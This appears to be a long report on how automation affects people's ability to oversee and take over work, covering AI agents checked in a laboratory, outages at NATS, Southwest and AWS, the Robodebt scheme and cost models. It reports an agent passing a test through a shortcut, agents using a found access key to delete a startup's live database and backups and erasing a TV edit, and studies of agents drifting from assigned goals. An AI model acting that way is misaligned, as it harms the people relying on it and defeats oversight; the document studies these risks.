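People who keep checking an agent's work might keep enough understanding to take over from it, depending on what the checking involves. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, examines this in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks.

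In one test, an agent had to analyse videos of fruit flies and compare how fast they moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

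An invoice agent could make a similar mistake by applying one supplier's tax rate to every invoice. The total would look right if the suppliers' rates were nearly the same, until a supplier with a different rate sent a large bill.

Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher used quick checks rather than trying to follow everything the agent did. One was a graph of the left and right legs, which should move in opposite directions as a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the graph can miss small errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks the difference can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

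Reading everything is rarely realistic. Passi and Singh describe another study, in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

Passi and Singh conclude that people can oversee an agent only if they know what it can and can't do, can see enough of what it is doing, can control it, and can step in before a mistake does damage. They think the makers of agents concentrate on ways to step in, such as pause buttons and requests for approval, and neglect the knowledge people need to use them. They recommend that firms assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise for it. Otherwise, these people may take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing, a position similar to that of AccComp's accountants.

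The laboratory probably makes oversight look easier than it is in an ordinary firm. Its scientists were testing agents, so finding mistakes was the purpose of their work rather than an interruption to it. They had also set the tasks themselves and knew roughly what the answers should be. A clerk who approves two hundred payments in a morning has neither advantage. The fieldwork also can't show how well the scientists would check after several years of leaving their research to agents, because the laboratory had not done so.

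The laboratory and AccComp cases both suggest that checking work depends on knowing how to do it. The scientists recognized the one-fly shortcut as a mistake because they knew the proper method was to average each fly first. An accountant at AccComp could have read every line of a report without noticing a missing entry if they did not know it should be there. A firm that plans to keep its staff competent by having them check the software therefore needs to make sure they can still do the work themselves.

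## Investigations of outages in automated functions

When an automated function fails on a large scale, regulators, politicians and customers want to know why. The resulting investigations often reconstruct the recovery minute by minute, and they cover real staff in a working organization whose customers are harmed by delays. Investigators can show where a recovery got stuck, but they cannot show whether it would have gone faster with less automation, because they cannot vary the conditions.

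### One flight plan on a public holiday

NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over the UK, receives a plan for nearly every flight that will enter its airspace. Software works out the UK part of the route and sends it to the system that supplies controllers' screens. In the late 1990s staff did most of this by hand. NATS automated much of it in 2004 and replaced the software in 2018 with a system built by Frequentis Comsoft. By August 2023 the new system had processed more than 15 million plans without delaying a flight. It handled 700 to 800 plans in a typical busy hour.

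NATS's flight planning system stopped at 8:32 a.m. on Monday 28 August 2023, a public holiday. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the cause was a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

A flight plan lists points along the route. Eurocontrol, which distributes the plans in Europe, had added extra points to this one, as it normally does. The software found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then looked for the point where it would leave. It accepted only points that also appeared in the airline's original plan, so it rejected the first two candidates. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore worked out a route on which the aircraft left UK airspace long before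 entering it.

The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself so that no false route could reach a controller. The backup took over, ran the same program on the same plan, and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply and equipment room, which protect against a broken machine but not against an error in a program that both machines run.

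### Sixty plans an hour

Staff immediately began entering plans by hand. They could manage about 60 an hour, or 8 percent of the typical busy rate. The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for this, because staff normally used them only to correct the few plans that the software rejected. A second centre, at Prestwick, had two more, but its staff had learned only to make minor changes to plans. In its own investigation, NATS found another bottleneck. Incoming plans now came out of a single printer, in a different format from usual, and staff had to translate each one before entering it.

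The controllers' system stores the next four hours of flight plans, which gave staff some time. But stored plans go out of date as flights change times and routes, so staff had to concentrate on updating the records of aircraft already in the air. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, then to 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00.

Under manual entry, the number of plans processed per hour fell by about 92 percent. About three quarters of the day's planned flights still operated, partly because the outage did not last all day, the limits did not cover flights from outside Europe, and NATS exempted 365 other flights. The failure caused no safety incidents, so manual entry met NATS's aim, which was to keep aircraft safe rather than keep traffic at its usual level. NATS estimated that matching even 80 percent of the software's capacity would have taken about 200 more staff, and the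 review panel agreed that this was not worth the cost.

### Four hours before the call to the manufacturer

Traffic could return to normal only once engineers had repaired the software, and that took most of the day.

| Time | Since the failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | 0:00 | Both systems disconnect themselves |
| 08:59 | 0:27 | An on-site engineer tries to restart the software |
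| 09:06 | 0:34 | The on-site team phones a specialist, who is on call at home |
| 10:12 | 1:40 | After remote attempts fail, the specialist agrees to come in |
| 11:47 | 3:15 | The specialist arrives |
| 11:53 | 3:21 | The team contacts NATS's design expert for the system |
| 12:39 | 4:07 | The design expert calls the manufacturer |
| 12:58 | 4:26 | The manufacturer explains how to isolate the faulty message |
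| 14:27 | 5:55 | The software processes flight plans again |
| 18:03 | 9:31 | The last traffic restrictions end |

On-site engineers at NATS each cover 50 to 60 systems, while a specialist covers about five. The specialist was at home because NATS set its engineers' rosters by the amount of planned maintenance, and that day, a public holiday, had none. Passenger numbers that day were among the highest of the year.

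The restarts failed because the software received the same flight plan each time. A separate message system supplies the plans and keeps each one in a queue until the software confirms that it has processed the plan. The software could never confirm this one, so it disconnected itself again after every restart. Engineers had set up a second queue to hold back new plans, and they believed that no plans were reaching the software. They therefore ruled out a single bad plan and searched for a more complicated fault.

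The manufacturer had built both systems and knew how the queues worked together. It estimated that it found a solution within 30 minutes of the call. A password problem then contributed to a 26-minute delay. The server that started first did not hold the password database, so it rejected the specialist's correct password.

NATS estimated that without the specialist's 95-minute journey, the same steps would have led to a likely solution by 11:23. That would probably not have prevented the first restrictions, which Eurocontrol announced at 10:45, but it could have made them milder and shorter.

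With hindsight, the engineers should have called the manufacturer much sooner. But NATS warned against making this a standard response, partly because its own engineers would then get less practice at solving problems and become less confident. A firm that sends every difficult fault to a supplier may recover faster at first, but after several years it may recover more slowly if the supplier is unavailable.

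### A check that disappeared in 2021

The review panel initially traced the fault to a programming mistake. NATS's design document described how to handle two places with the same code, but the manufacturer left this logic out of the software. Both companies said that testing could not reasonably have caught such a rare combination of circumstances.

In June 2024, after the panel had finished its report, NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that it would not have failed. The panel published this result in an addendum, Appendix F. The 2018 version had also lacked the logic for duplicate codes, but a separate check would have flagged the route as invalid. The software would then have set that one plan aside for staff and continued with the rest. In 2021 the manufacturer rewrote much of the software to support a change in Scottish airspace, and the new version did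 not include the check, which NATS had never known existed.

The record of 15 million plans is less reassuring than it sounds because it combines two substantially different programs. The one that failed had been in use for about two years. Managers who use a long record of success to decide how much fallback capacity to keep should count only from the last major software change.

It is also an example of a firm losing knowledge of what its automation does, although this firm may never have had that knowledge. Similarly, an invoice office's payment software might check for impossible bank details without anyone at the office having asked for the check. If the supplier rewrote the software and dropped the check, the office would find out only when an invoice contained such details.

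The old check also shows how much the manual workload depends on the way automation stops. Staff would have had to process only one plan by hand under the 2018 version, but had to process all of them under the 2021 version.

### Whether the staff had lost their skills

Loss of individual skill explains little of this. NATS concluded that its staff were properly trained and qualified, and the manufacturer told the panel that NATS's engineers could not reasonably have found the cause without its help. Staff may have entered plans more slowly than their predecessors did in the 1990s, since nobody compared the two, but even at twice the speed they would have processed only 120 plans an hour.

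NATS was mainly short of people who could enter flight plans and of knowledge about how its systems fitted together. It had detailed documents for each of its roughly 270 systems, but no readily available diagram of the connections between them. NATS considered one effectively impossible to keep up to date and classed its absence as a minor finding, but the Civil Aviation Authority's panel thought it was a major one.

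Some evidence supports Bainbridge's concern about lack of practice. NATS reported that its technical teams had limited experience of unusual events, mainly because its systems worked so well. The checklist for staff who manage traffic flow listed an expected outage of up to one hour. Controllers and managers took part in incident exercises, but on-call engineers and design experts did not.

The knowledge may also become scarcer. NATS once planned to replace these systems by 2015 and now expects to do so in 2030. By then, according to the panel, the people who know how to maintain the old ones will have retired.

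### Southwest Airlines loses track of its crews

Southwest Airlines uses one program to rearrange its aircraft after a disruption and another to reassign its pilots and flight attendants. The airline's chief operating officer told a US Senate committee that Southwest was completing 99.1 percent of its flights in the last quarter of 2022, its best rate in several years (Watterson, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*). That figure reflects the work of the whole airline, so it doesn't show how much the crew software contributed.

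On 21 December a severe winter storm reached Denver and then Chicago, where a quarter of Southwest's flight crews were based. The airline cancelled many flights at short notice, and each cancellation left a crew out of place for its next flights. The crew software could find new assignments only if its records showed the crews' current schedules, and the schedulers who had to update those records fell behind. By 24 December crew scheduling had replaced the weather as the airline's main problem.

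The software kept working throughout. Out-of-date crew records caused the failure, which was systemic in Skraaning and Jamieson's terms. In its final summary of the event, Southwest Airlines (2023) blamed the pace of the cancellations, which had forced staff to rely on slow manual processes.

The president of the pilots' union told the same Senate committee that, during that fallback, crews had spent hours on hold trying to reach the schedulers (Murray, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*). On each day of the disruption, between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots travelled as passengers. Southwest had enough pilots, but it could not match them with aircraft quickly enough.

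Southwest recovered by cutting its schedule from a holiday peak of about 4,000 flights a day to about 1,500 a day from 27 to 29 December and moving crews and aircraft to where they were needed. It resumed a full schedule on 30 December, nine days after the storm began and six days after crew scheduling became the main problem. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) puts the total at 16,900 cancelled flights and more than two million stranded passengers.

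Part of the trouble came from keeping the crew records current, which people still did by hand, so it is hard to blame this on too much automation. Murray argued that Southwest had invested too little in its crew technology. Afterwards the airline improved the software so that it could work through a backlog of broken schedules, and trained a reserve group of employees to help the schedulers.

Murray also testified that other airlines had used the same crew software during the storm without problems. If so, the software alone can't explain the breakdown. But the union had been criticizing Southwest's management for years, and the other airlines had different route networks and may have suffered less from the weather.

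In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida had already led to a similar breakdown and more than 2,200 cancelled flights, according to Murray. Some schedulers had presumably gained experience from it, but that may not have helped much when the number of changes exceeded what they could process, just as faster typing would not have been enough at NATS.

### Amazon's missing address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its DynamoDB database depends on hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which tell programs which machines to contact. AWS's automation updates these records as machines fail or are added, and it spreads traffic among the machines.

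AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this automation deleted an address on the night of 19 October 2025. Several copies of one program install new address lists, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. The sequence went roughly like this:

1. One copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second copy installed a much newer list.
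3. The first copy finally installed its own list, which was now out of date, over the newer one.
4. The second copy cleaned up old lists and deleted the one that the first had just installed.

This left the database's main address in northern Virginia blank, and the automation could not repair it. Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

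The whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours because other systems had fallen behind. For example, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connection with many of them. When the database came back, the management system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that its attempts timed out before finishing, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Engineers tried several remedies, then limited new requests and restarted some of the machines. All the servers were connected again three hours after the database was repaired.

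Some of the recovery involved turning automation off. One system kept removing healthy machines from service because its health checks were giving inconsistent results, and engineers stopped this by disabling the automatic response. AWS also switched off the faulty address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. The company must have managed the addresses some other way in the meantime, but its summary doesn't describe how.

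AWS's customers could not repair its machines, however skilled their own staff were. The outage disrupted the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*. Those who kept a copy of their database in another region could still use it, though it might lack the latest changes. For a firm that rents its automation, fallback capacity may depend more on arrangements like this than on what its staff can do by hand.

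### AI agents that delete data

In April 2026 an AI agent working in Cursor, a tool for writing software, deleted the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups. These sources are a news story and a blog post, not an investigation, and it is unclear how long the company took to recover.

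A similar case wasted more working time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server erased the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, destroying months of work.

NATS, Southwest and AWS could resume work once they had repaired their systems or brought their records up to date. But even an expert can't restore deleted data without a copy, so the most useful precaution against this kind of failure is a backup that the agent can't delete.

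These cases are also weak evidence about the lumberjack effect. At PocketOS, the agent was doing another job and happened to have access to the database. It had not been running the database for years while its operators fell out of practice. Staff mainly had to repair the damage the agent had done, rather than take over its work.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage. Calculating a failure rate from its count would require knowing how many agents were at work.

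Agents would provide a better test of the lumberjack effect if they ran a whole function, such as responding to software faults. The engineer Boris Tane has proposed that agents handle every alarm first and call a person only for problems they cannot solve. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares this to automating a control system with perhaps the most complex software people have ever built.

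Under Tane's proposal, engineers would lose practice on ordinary faults and see only the hardest ones, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. But agents could also speed up recovery. An agent that could interpret both systems at NATS might have detected within minutes that the same flight plan kept returning.

### The four outages compared

| Outage | Routine gain | Trigger | Fallback | Recovery time |
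|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATS, August 2023 | 700 to 800 flight plans in a busy hour | A valid plan that the software could not process | Manual entry of about 60 plans an hour | 6 hours for the software, 9.5 for traffic limits |
| Southwest, December 2022 | Automatic reassignment of crews after ordinary disruptions | A storm, then outdated crew records | Schedulers working by phone and by hand | 9 days from the start of the storm |
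| AWS, October 2025 | Constant updates to hundreds of thousands of addresses | Two copies of a program interfering with each other | Repairs by engineers, and customers' copies elsewhere | 2.6 hours for the addresses, 14.5 overall |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Help with programming, of unknown value | An agent deleting the live database | Backups, which the agent also deleted | Unclear |

These recovery times are not directly comparable, because each depends on what counts as recovered. NATS's software was working again after six hours, but Bristol Airport was still dealing with misplaced crews and aircraft a week later. A firm comparing its recovery time with another's needs to know whether both firms measured the time until the repair, the return to normal output, or the end of the backlog.

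NATS, Southwest and AWS all recovered partly by doing less. NATS limited flights, Southwest cancelled most of its schedule, and AWS restricted new requests. None could stop operating completely, but each could reduce its workload until people and machines caught up. Southwest waited until 26 December to make its deepest cut, and its operation ran smoothly as soon as it made that cut.

An invoice office with enough trained clerks to do 8 percent of its normal work would face the same choice. It could decide in advance which invoices to pay first, such as those from small suppliers that might otherwise run out of money. NATS's priority was to update the records of the aircraft closest to entering UK airspace.

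### The failures that nobody investigates

Investigators mostly study outages that went badly. AWS commits to publishing a report only when a failure has broad and significant effects on customers. At NATS, only two technical events delayed flights between January and October 2023, though its engineers dealt with many smaller faults. The reports on the 28 August failure contain little about how well the engineers handled those smaller faults.

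Firms cannot be compared using only investigations of slow recoveries. Suppose that staff at a heavily automated firm recover quickly from 95 of every 100 faults, and staff at a less automated firm from 80. For every 100 faults, investigators will find five slow recoveries at the first firm and twenty at the second. If they write a detailed report on one from each, the firms will look equally bad.

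These outages also had no less automated counterpart to compare them with. For example, no parallel operation with more clerks and less software was managing the same flights over the UK on 28 August 2023. Such an operation would almost certainly have had more people who could enter flight plans, so it would probably have kept more traffic moving after a failure. But that would not show whether each clerk was better at the work, which is closer to what the laboratory experiments measure.

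Investigations also leave out the failures that automation prevented. NATS argued that entering plans by hand on a large scale would cause more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. If clerks made a serious error in one plan in 100,000, a low rate assumed here for illustration, they would have made 150 serious errors in 15 million plans. If software had prevented those errors, no regulator would have ordered an inquiry into any of the 150 flights.

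## Wrong automated decisions that raise no alarm

At NATS, Southwest and AWS, flights stopped or websites went down, so staff soon knew they had to step in. Automation can also keep running while it makes wrong decisions. No alarm sounds, and the people harmed may be the first to notice. The lumberjack effect may not apply to failures like these, because they give nobody a reason to take over.

Automation can go wrong quietly in at least three ways, and an invoice office could experience all of them:

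- An error can exist from the start. A programmer enters the wrong tax rate for one type of invoice, and the software applies it from the first day.
- The world can change while the software stays the same. A fraud check may look for tricks that were common three years ago. As fraudsters adopt new ones, the check flags fewer invoices, which looks like an improvement.
- The software's own behaviour can change. An AI agent that must pay suppliers promptly and query doubtful invoices may gradually query fewer of them, because each query delays a payment.

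Slow drift is a gradual move away from what a function's owners want, with no sudden breakdown. The outdated fraud check and the changing agent are examples, but the wrong tax rate is not, because it is equally wrong from the first day. A good test before launch could catch the wrong tax rate, but only repeated checks can catch drift. The accounting firm AccComp avoided one source of drift because its vendor updated the software whenever tax law changed.

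### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. A royal commission, a high-level public inquiry, reported on it in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

The benefit a person could receive each fortnight depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had tax office earnings figures that often covered a whole year. Its software divided these earnings evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

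Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. They correctly reported no earnings for the 13 fortnights on benefits. But the software spreads the tax office's annual figure of A$26,000 evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so it counts A$13,000 as unreported earnings and calculates a debt.

The department had compared its records with tax data for years, but staff used to investigate a mismatch before they claimed a debt.

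| Step | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | About 20,000 files a year, those most likely to involve large overpayments | About 20,000 letters a week from September 2016 |
| Checking the mismatch | An officer read the file and contacted the person | A letter told the person to explain it online |
| Finding pay records | The officer could require employers to supply them | The person had to find them, sometimes from five years earlier |
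| Averaging earnings | In limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement | Automatic if the person did not supply acceptable details |

Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. This reduced calls, but it also removed one way for the department to learn of mistakes. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them.

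### Five years of warnings

Many people noticed the error, some of them before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department prepared a chapter-by-chapter summary of the commission's report, and Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, collected the objections from public servants. These are some of the main warnings:

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
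|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging does not fit the law | The proposal that goes to Cabinet does not mention averaging |
| 2014 | Human Services finds that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differ from debts worked out by hand | Development continues |
| Mid-2015 | About 60 percent of people in a pilot do not respond | A draft brief for the department's head goes no further |
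| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, objects to raising debts that people do not owe | The online system starts in July |
| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging is unlawful | The department neither appeals nor stops averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice reaches the same conclusion | Nobody has the advice finalised or acts on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged earnings alone cannot establish a debt | The government stops relying on them alone in November |

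People therefore noticed the error in Robodebt, but it persisted. Taylor wrote that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act." The difficulty was getting the warning to someone able and willing to stop the scheme.

Some officials made this harder. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

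The tribunal could have raised the alarm, but it did not publish decisions at the level where most of these cases ended. The department corrected individual debts as ordered and kept using the same method on everyone else. An invoice office would make the same mistake if it refunded each supplier who complained without investigating why the complaints were alike.

Two lawsuits in 2019 forced a change. In the first, the department recalculated the plaintiff's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The second ended in a settlement and a court declaration that averaged earnings were not enough to establish a debt. By then the department had relied on averaging for more than four years, and the first legal warning was five years old. The government agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.75 billion in debts.

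### Whether a person in the loop would have helped

People were in the loop for much of the Robodebt scheme, although IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who took the commission's key message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. From July 2015, a year before the online system, staff ran a manual version that also relied on averaging. In early 2017 the government added a manual step before the system could average anyone's earnings, but averaging still produced between about 52 and 66 percent of the debts over the next three financial years.

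These staff applied the same wrong rule as the software. Taylor recognized that the rule was wrong but had no authority to change it.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also suggests that human involvement is not enough. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). It ordered parents to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of minor mistakes. A parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), found that an innocent administrative error could trigger a fraud investigation, the Associated Press reported.

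Officials assessed these claims, yet the injustice lasted far longer than Robodebt. An office using paper files could also apply the policy of demanding full repayment for a small mistake just as harshly.

Neither scandal shows an automated function drifting from its original behavior. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission's point that Robodebt's coded rules would stay in place until people changed them. The software also did roughly what the scheme's designers wanted. It was unlawful, but a manager who compared it only with its specification would have found nothing wrong.

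### AI agents that drift from their instructions

The evidence on drift comes mainly from experiments with AI agents. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated agents on long tasks for "goal drift," in which an agent departs from its assigned goal because other goals compete with it or because it has been pursuing another goal as a means to an end. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and when the researchers pressured them to abandon the goal. One likely reason is that the agents increasingly copied patterns from their earlier work as the record of that work grew.

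For example, a manager in an invoice office might tell an agent to approve small invoices quickly for three days during a month-end rush. On the fourth day the instruction has expired, but the agent's record is full of quick approvals, and it keeps approving invoices quickly.

Newer agents are harder to divert from their assigned goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents mostly kept to the goal of maximizing profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market, even under pressure. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from that goal, they often drifted too and failed to correct it.

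A firm might replace a drifting agent with a better one and still have the problem, because the new agent learns the job from the old one's files. To check for this, the firm could give the new agent the same hundred invoices twice, once with the old files and once with only the written instructions. If the decisions differ, someone should find out which are right before the agent starts work.

The researchers deliberately put the agents under pressure, so the results don't show how often agents drift in ordinary use. They also measured the behaviour of the agents, not of the people supervising them. To test for something like the lumberjack effect, researchers would have to vary how much of a task an agent does, make the agent drift slowly, and measure how long experienced staff take to notice.

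### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that drift could affect whole societies. In their view, economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. Workers can strike or avoid industries they object to, and a state funded by taxes on their wages has a reason to keep them content. If AI does most of the work, people lose this influence, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

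Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to faster, cheaper rivals. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace. A firm could then lose its fallback capacity before it automates anything.

Robodebt partly supports this view. The scheme removed most of the compliance officers' role in the decisions, and with it many opportunities to object. But officers who did object achieved little. Courts stopped the scheme, which they could do because they were independent of the department. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that such outside checks may weaken too, since companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

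*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for assuming, openly or not, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. An interruption, such as a long outage or an expensive lawsuit, could act as an alarm and lead a firm, and perhaps its rivals, to retrain staff.

Gradual disempowerment remains a theoretical argument. Its main economic figures, such as the roughly 60 percent of US output that has gone to workers for over a century, describe the arrangement that AI will disrupt if the argument is right. They don't measure how much control any firm has lost.

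### What carries over when nobody takes over

Robodebt only appeared to improve routine performance. It sent letters at about fifty times the old rate of reviews, but it cost the government A$971 million and saved about A$406 million, far less than the expected A$4.77 billion. A function with a built-in error may never have produced a routine gain to offset its failures. Drift is closer to the lumberjack effect, because the automation may have worked well for years before it went wrong.

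Staff also lose situation awareness when organizations automate whole functions, and this matters more when an error raises no alarm. A clerk who has stopped following the payment run will still find out about an outage. But if the software pays the wrong amounts, the clerk will suspect a problem only if they know roughly what the right amounts are. Staff may not notice that they are losing this knowledge, as happened with AccComp's accountants.

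When wrong automated decisions raise no alarm, nothing prompts anyone to take over, so return-to-manual performance has no clear counterpart. A firm could instead measure how long it takes to notice a problem, how long it then takes to stop the wrong decisions, and how many past decisions it can find and correct. In the Robodebt case, most of the delay was in stopping the wrong decisions. Firms can't rely on their outage plans to help, and it is uncertain whether resilience rules cover a service that is wrong but never interrupted.

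Robodebt doesn't clearly show that people notice errors later when automation does more of the work, though that seems plausible. The manual version of the scheme ran for a year without much public attention. After the online system began sending 20,000 letters a week, newspapers were full of complaints within about three months. The added automation harmed more people at once, which made the error harder to overlook.

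Whether anyone reports an error depends on whom it hurts. An underpaid supplier will phone the invoice office the same week, but an overpaid one may say nothing for years. A firm should therefore look hardest for errors that benefit the people best placed to report them.

### How long a monthly check takes to catch a rise in errors

If nobody complains, a firm has to find the errors itself. Suppose its software makes 10,000 decisions a month, and reviewers check 200 of them at random. Normally 1 percent are wrong, so the reviewers find about two errors a month. The manager investigates if they find seven or more, which would happen by chance only about once in 18 years.

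The error rate then rises to 3 percent, and the reviewers can expect to find six errors a month. The actual number will vary. If errors occur independently, the Poisson distribution approximates the probability of finding exactly k errors when the average is m:

P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ / k!

With an average of six errors a month, the probability of finding six or fewer is about 61 percent. The alarm at seven therefore sounds in only 39 percent of months, even though the error rate has tripled.

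This assumes that the reviewers recognize every error they see. If they spot only half, they will find about three a month after the rise, and the alarm will hardly ever sound. The manager could reset the alarm to sound at five errors, which would keep false alarms about as rare as before, but it would still sound in only 18 percent of months.

| Errors that reviewers spot | Alarm sounds at | Chance of an alarm each month | Average wait | Extra wrong decisions by then |
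|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 39% | 2.5 months | About 500 |
| Half | 7 | 3% | 30 months | About 6,000 |
| Half | 5 | 18% | 5.4 months | About 1,100 |

The lumberjack effect could return here in another form. If reviewers get worse at spotting errors because the software now does their old work, the firm will take longer to notice when the software goes wrong. Their loss of skill can even hide a rise in errors completely. Suppose they go from spotting every error to spotting half, while the true error rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent. They will still find about two errors a month, so the manager's chart will stay flat.

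A manager can measure how many errors the reviewers catch by adding decisions known to be wrong to the sample. Adding up results over several months also makes the rise easier to detect. Over six months, reviewers who spot half the errors would find about 18 after the rise, compared with 6 before it. An alarm set at 14 errors would detect the rise 86 percent of the time and give a false alarm in fewer than 1 percent of six-month periods. But the office may make another 1,200 wrong decisions while it waits.

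### Human offices drift too

An office that works by hand may not notice its errors any sooner than an automated one. Clerks pick up shortcuts from each other, managers relax a rule during a busy month and forget to restore it, and new staff learn the relaxed version. Different clerks also make different mistakes, and they may not record the reasons for their decisions. If an office finds that one clerk has been misreading a tax rule since 2021, it may have to reopen thousands of files to find the affected invoices.

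Software that follows fixed rules treats similar cases alike, so correcting a wrong rule fixes all future decisions, and a search of the records can find past decisions that the rule affected. This probably made it easier to identify the 381,000 people whom the Australian government had to repay. But a wrong rule affects everyone it covers, while a confused clerk affects only the cases that clerk handles.

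Stored decisions also make larger checks possible. If the office in the example reviewed 1,000 decisions a month instead of 200, and its reviewers spotted every error, an alarm set at 20 errors would catch the rise in the error rate to 3 percent in 98 percent of months. Another program could do some of this checking cheaply, if it did not make the same mistakes as the first. AI agents are harder to audit in this way because they may treat similar cases differently.

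An audit can also miss errors if it uses the wrong standard. The Ombudsman examined Robodebt's rules in 2017 and was satisfied that the system calculated debts accurately from the information it had. This was true in a narrow sense, since the software made no arithmetic mistakes when it divided annual earnings by the number of fortnights. Ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's report for years as proof that the scheme was sound.

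The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts and consider giving a separate body the power to monitor and audit such systems. On a smaller scale, an invoice office could have an experienced accountant from outside the team calculate fifty payments once a year from the original contracts and invoices, without seeing the software's answers, and then compare the two sets of figures.

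## Cost models of accepting rare severe breakdowns

Spare clerks, independent audits and regular practice cost money, and a firm whose software rarely fails may get little from them for years. It may reasonably decide to do without them and accept an occasional severe breakdown. Whether that is a good decision depends on how often the software fails, how much harm each failure does and who bears it. Economic models can combine these factors, but for rare failures their inputs are usually rough estimates.

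### Choosing between a person and a machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a simple criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. It compares the expected value of each option, meaning its average result over many cases. The calculation uses the frequency of failures, the rates at which the person and the machine each miss failures and raise false alarms, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions.

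Let p be the probability that something is wrong, M the probability of missing it, and F the probability of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. If each mistake has a cost compared with the right decision, then:

expected cost per case = p × M × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × F × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose 1 percent of the invoices an office receives are fraudulent. Missing one costs £5,000, and querying a genuine one wastes £20 of staff time. A clerk misses 10 percent of the frauds and queries 2 percent of the genuine invoices, while software misses 5 percent and queries 4 percent. The clerk's mistakes cost an average of £5.40 per invoice and the software's £3.29, so the software should do the checking. If only one invoice in 10,000 were fraudulent, the clerk's mistakes would cost an average of 45p and the software's 82p, so the clerk should do it.

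This criterion suits separate decisions, where a mistake on one invoice doesn't make the next one harder to handle. An outage stops all decisions at once, and its cost depends on how well people take over. But the same reasoning about averages can extend to outages.

### A yearly test for a firm

Suppose a firm is considering more automation. Let G be the yearly gain from lower costs and fewer everyday errors, and p the probability of a severe failure in any year. Let L be the extra loss from such a failure, compared with what the firm's present arrangements would lead to, and s the share of that loss that the firm itself would bear. A firm that cares only about its own average profit will automate if:

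G > p × L × s

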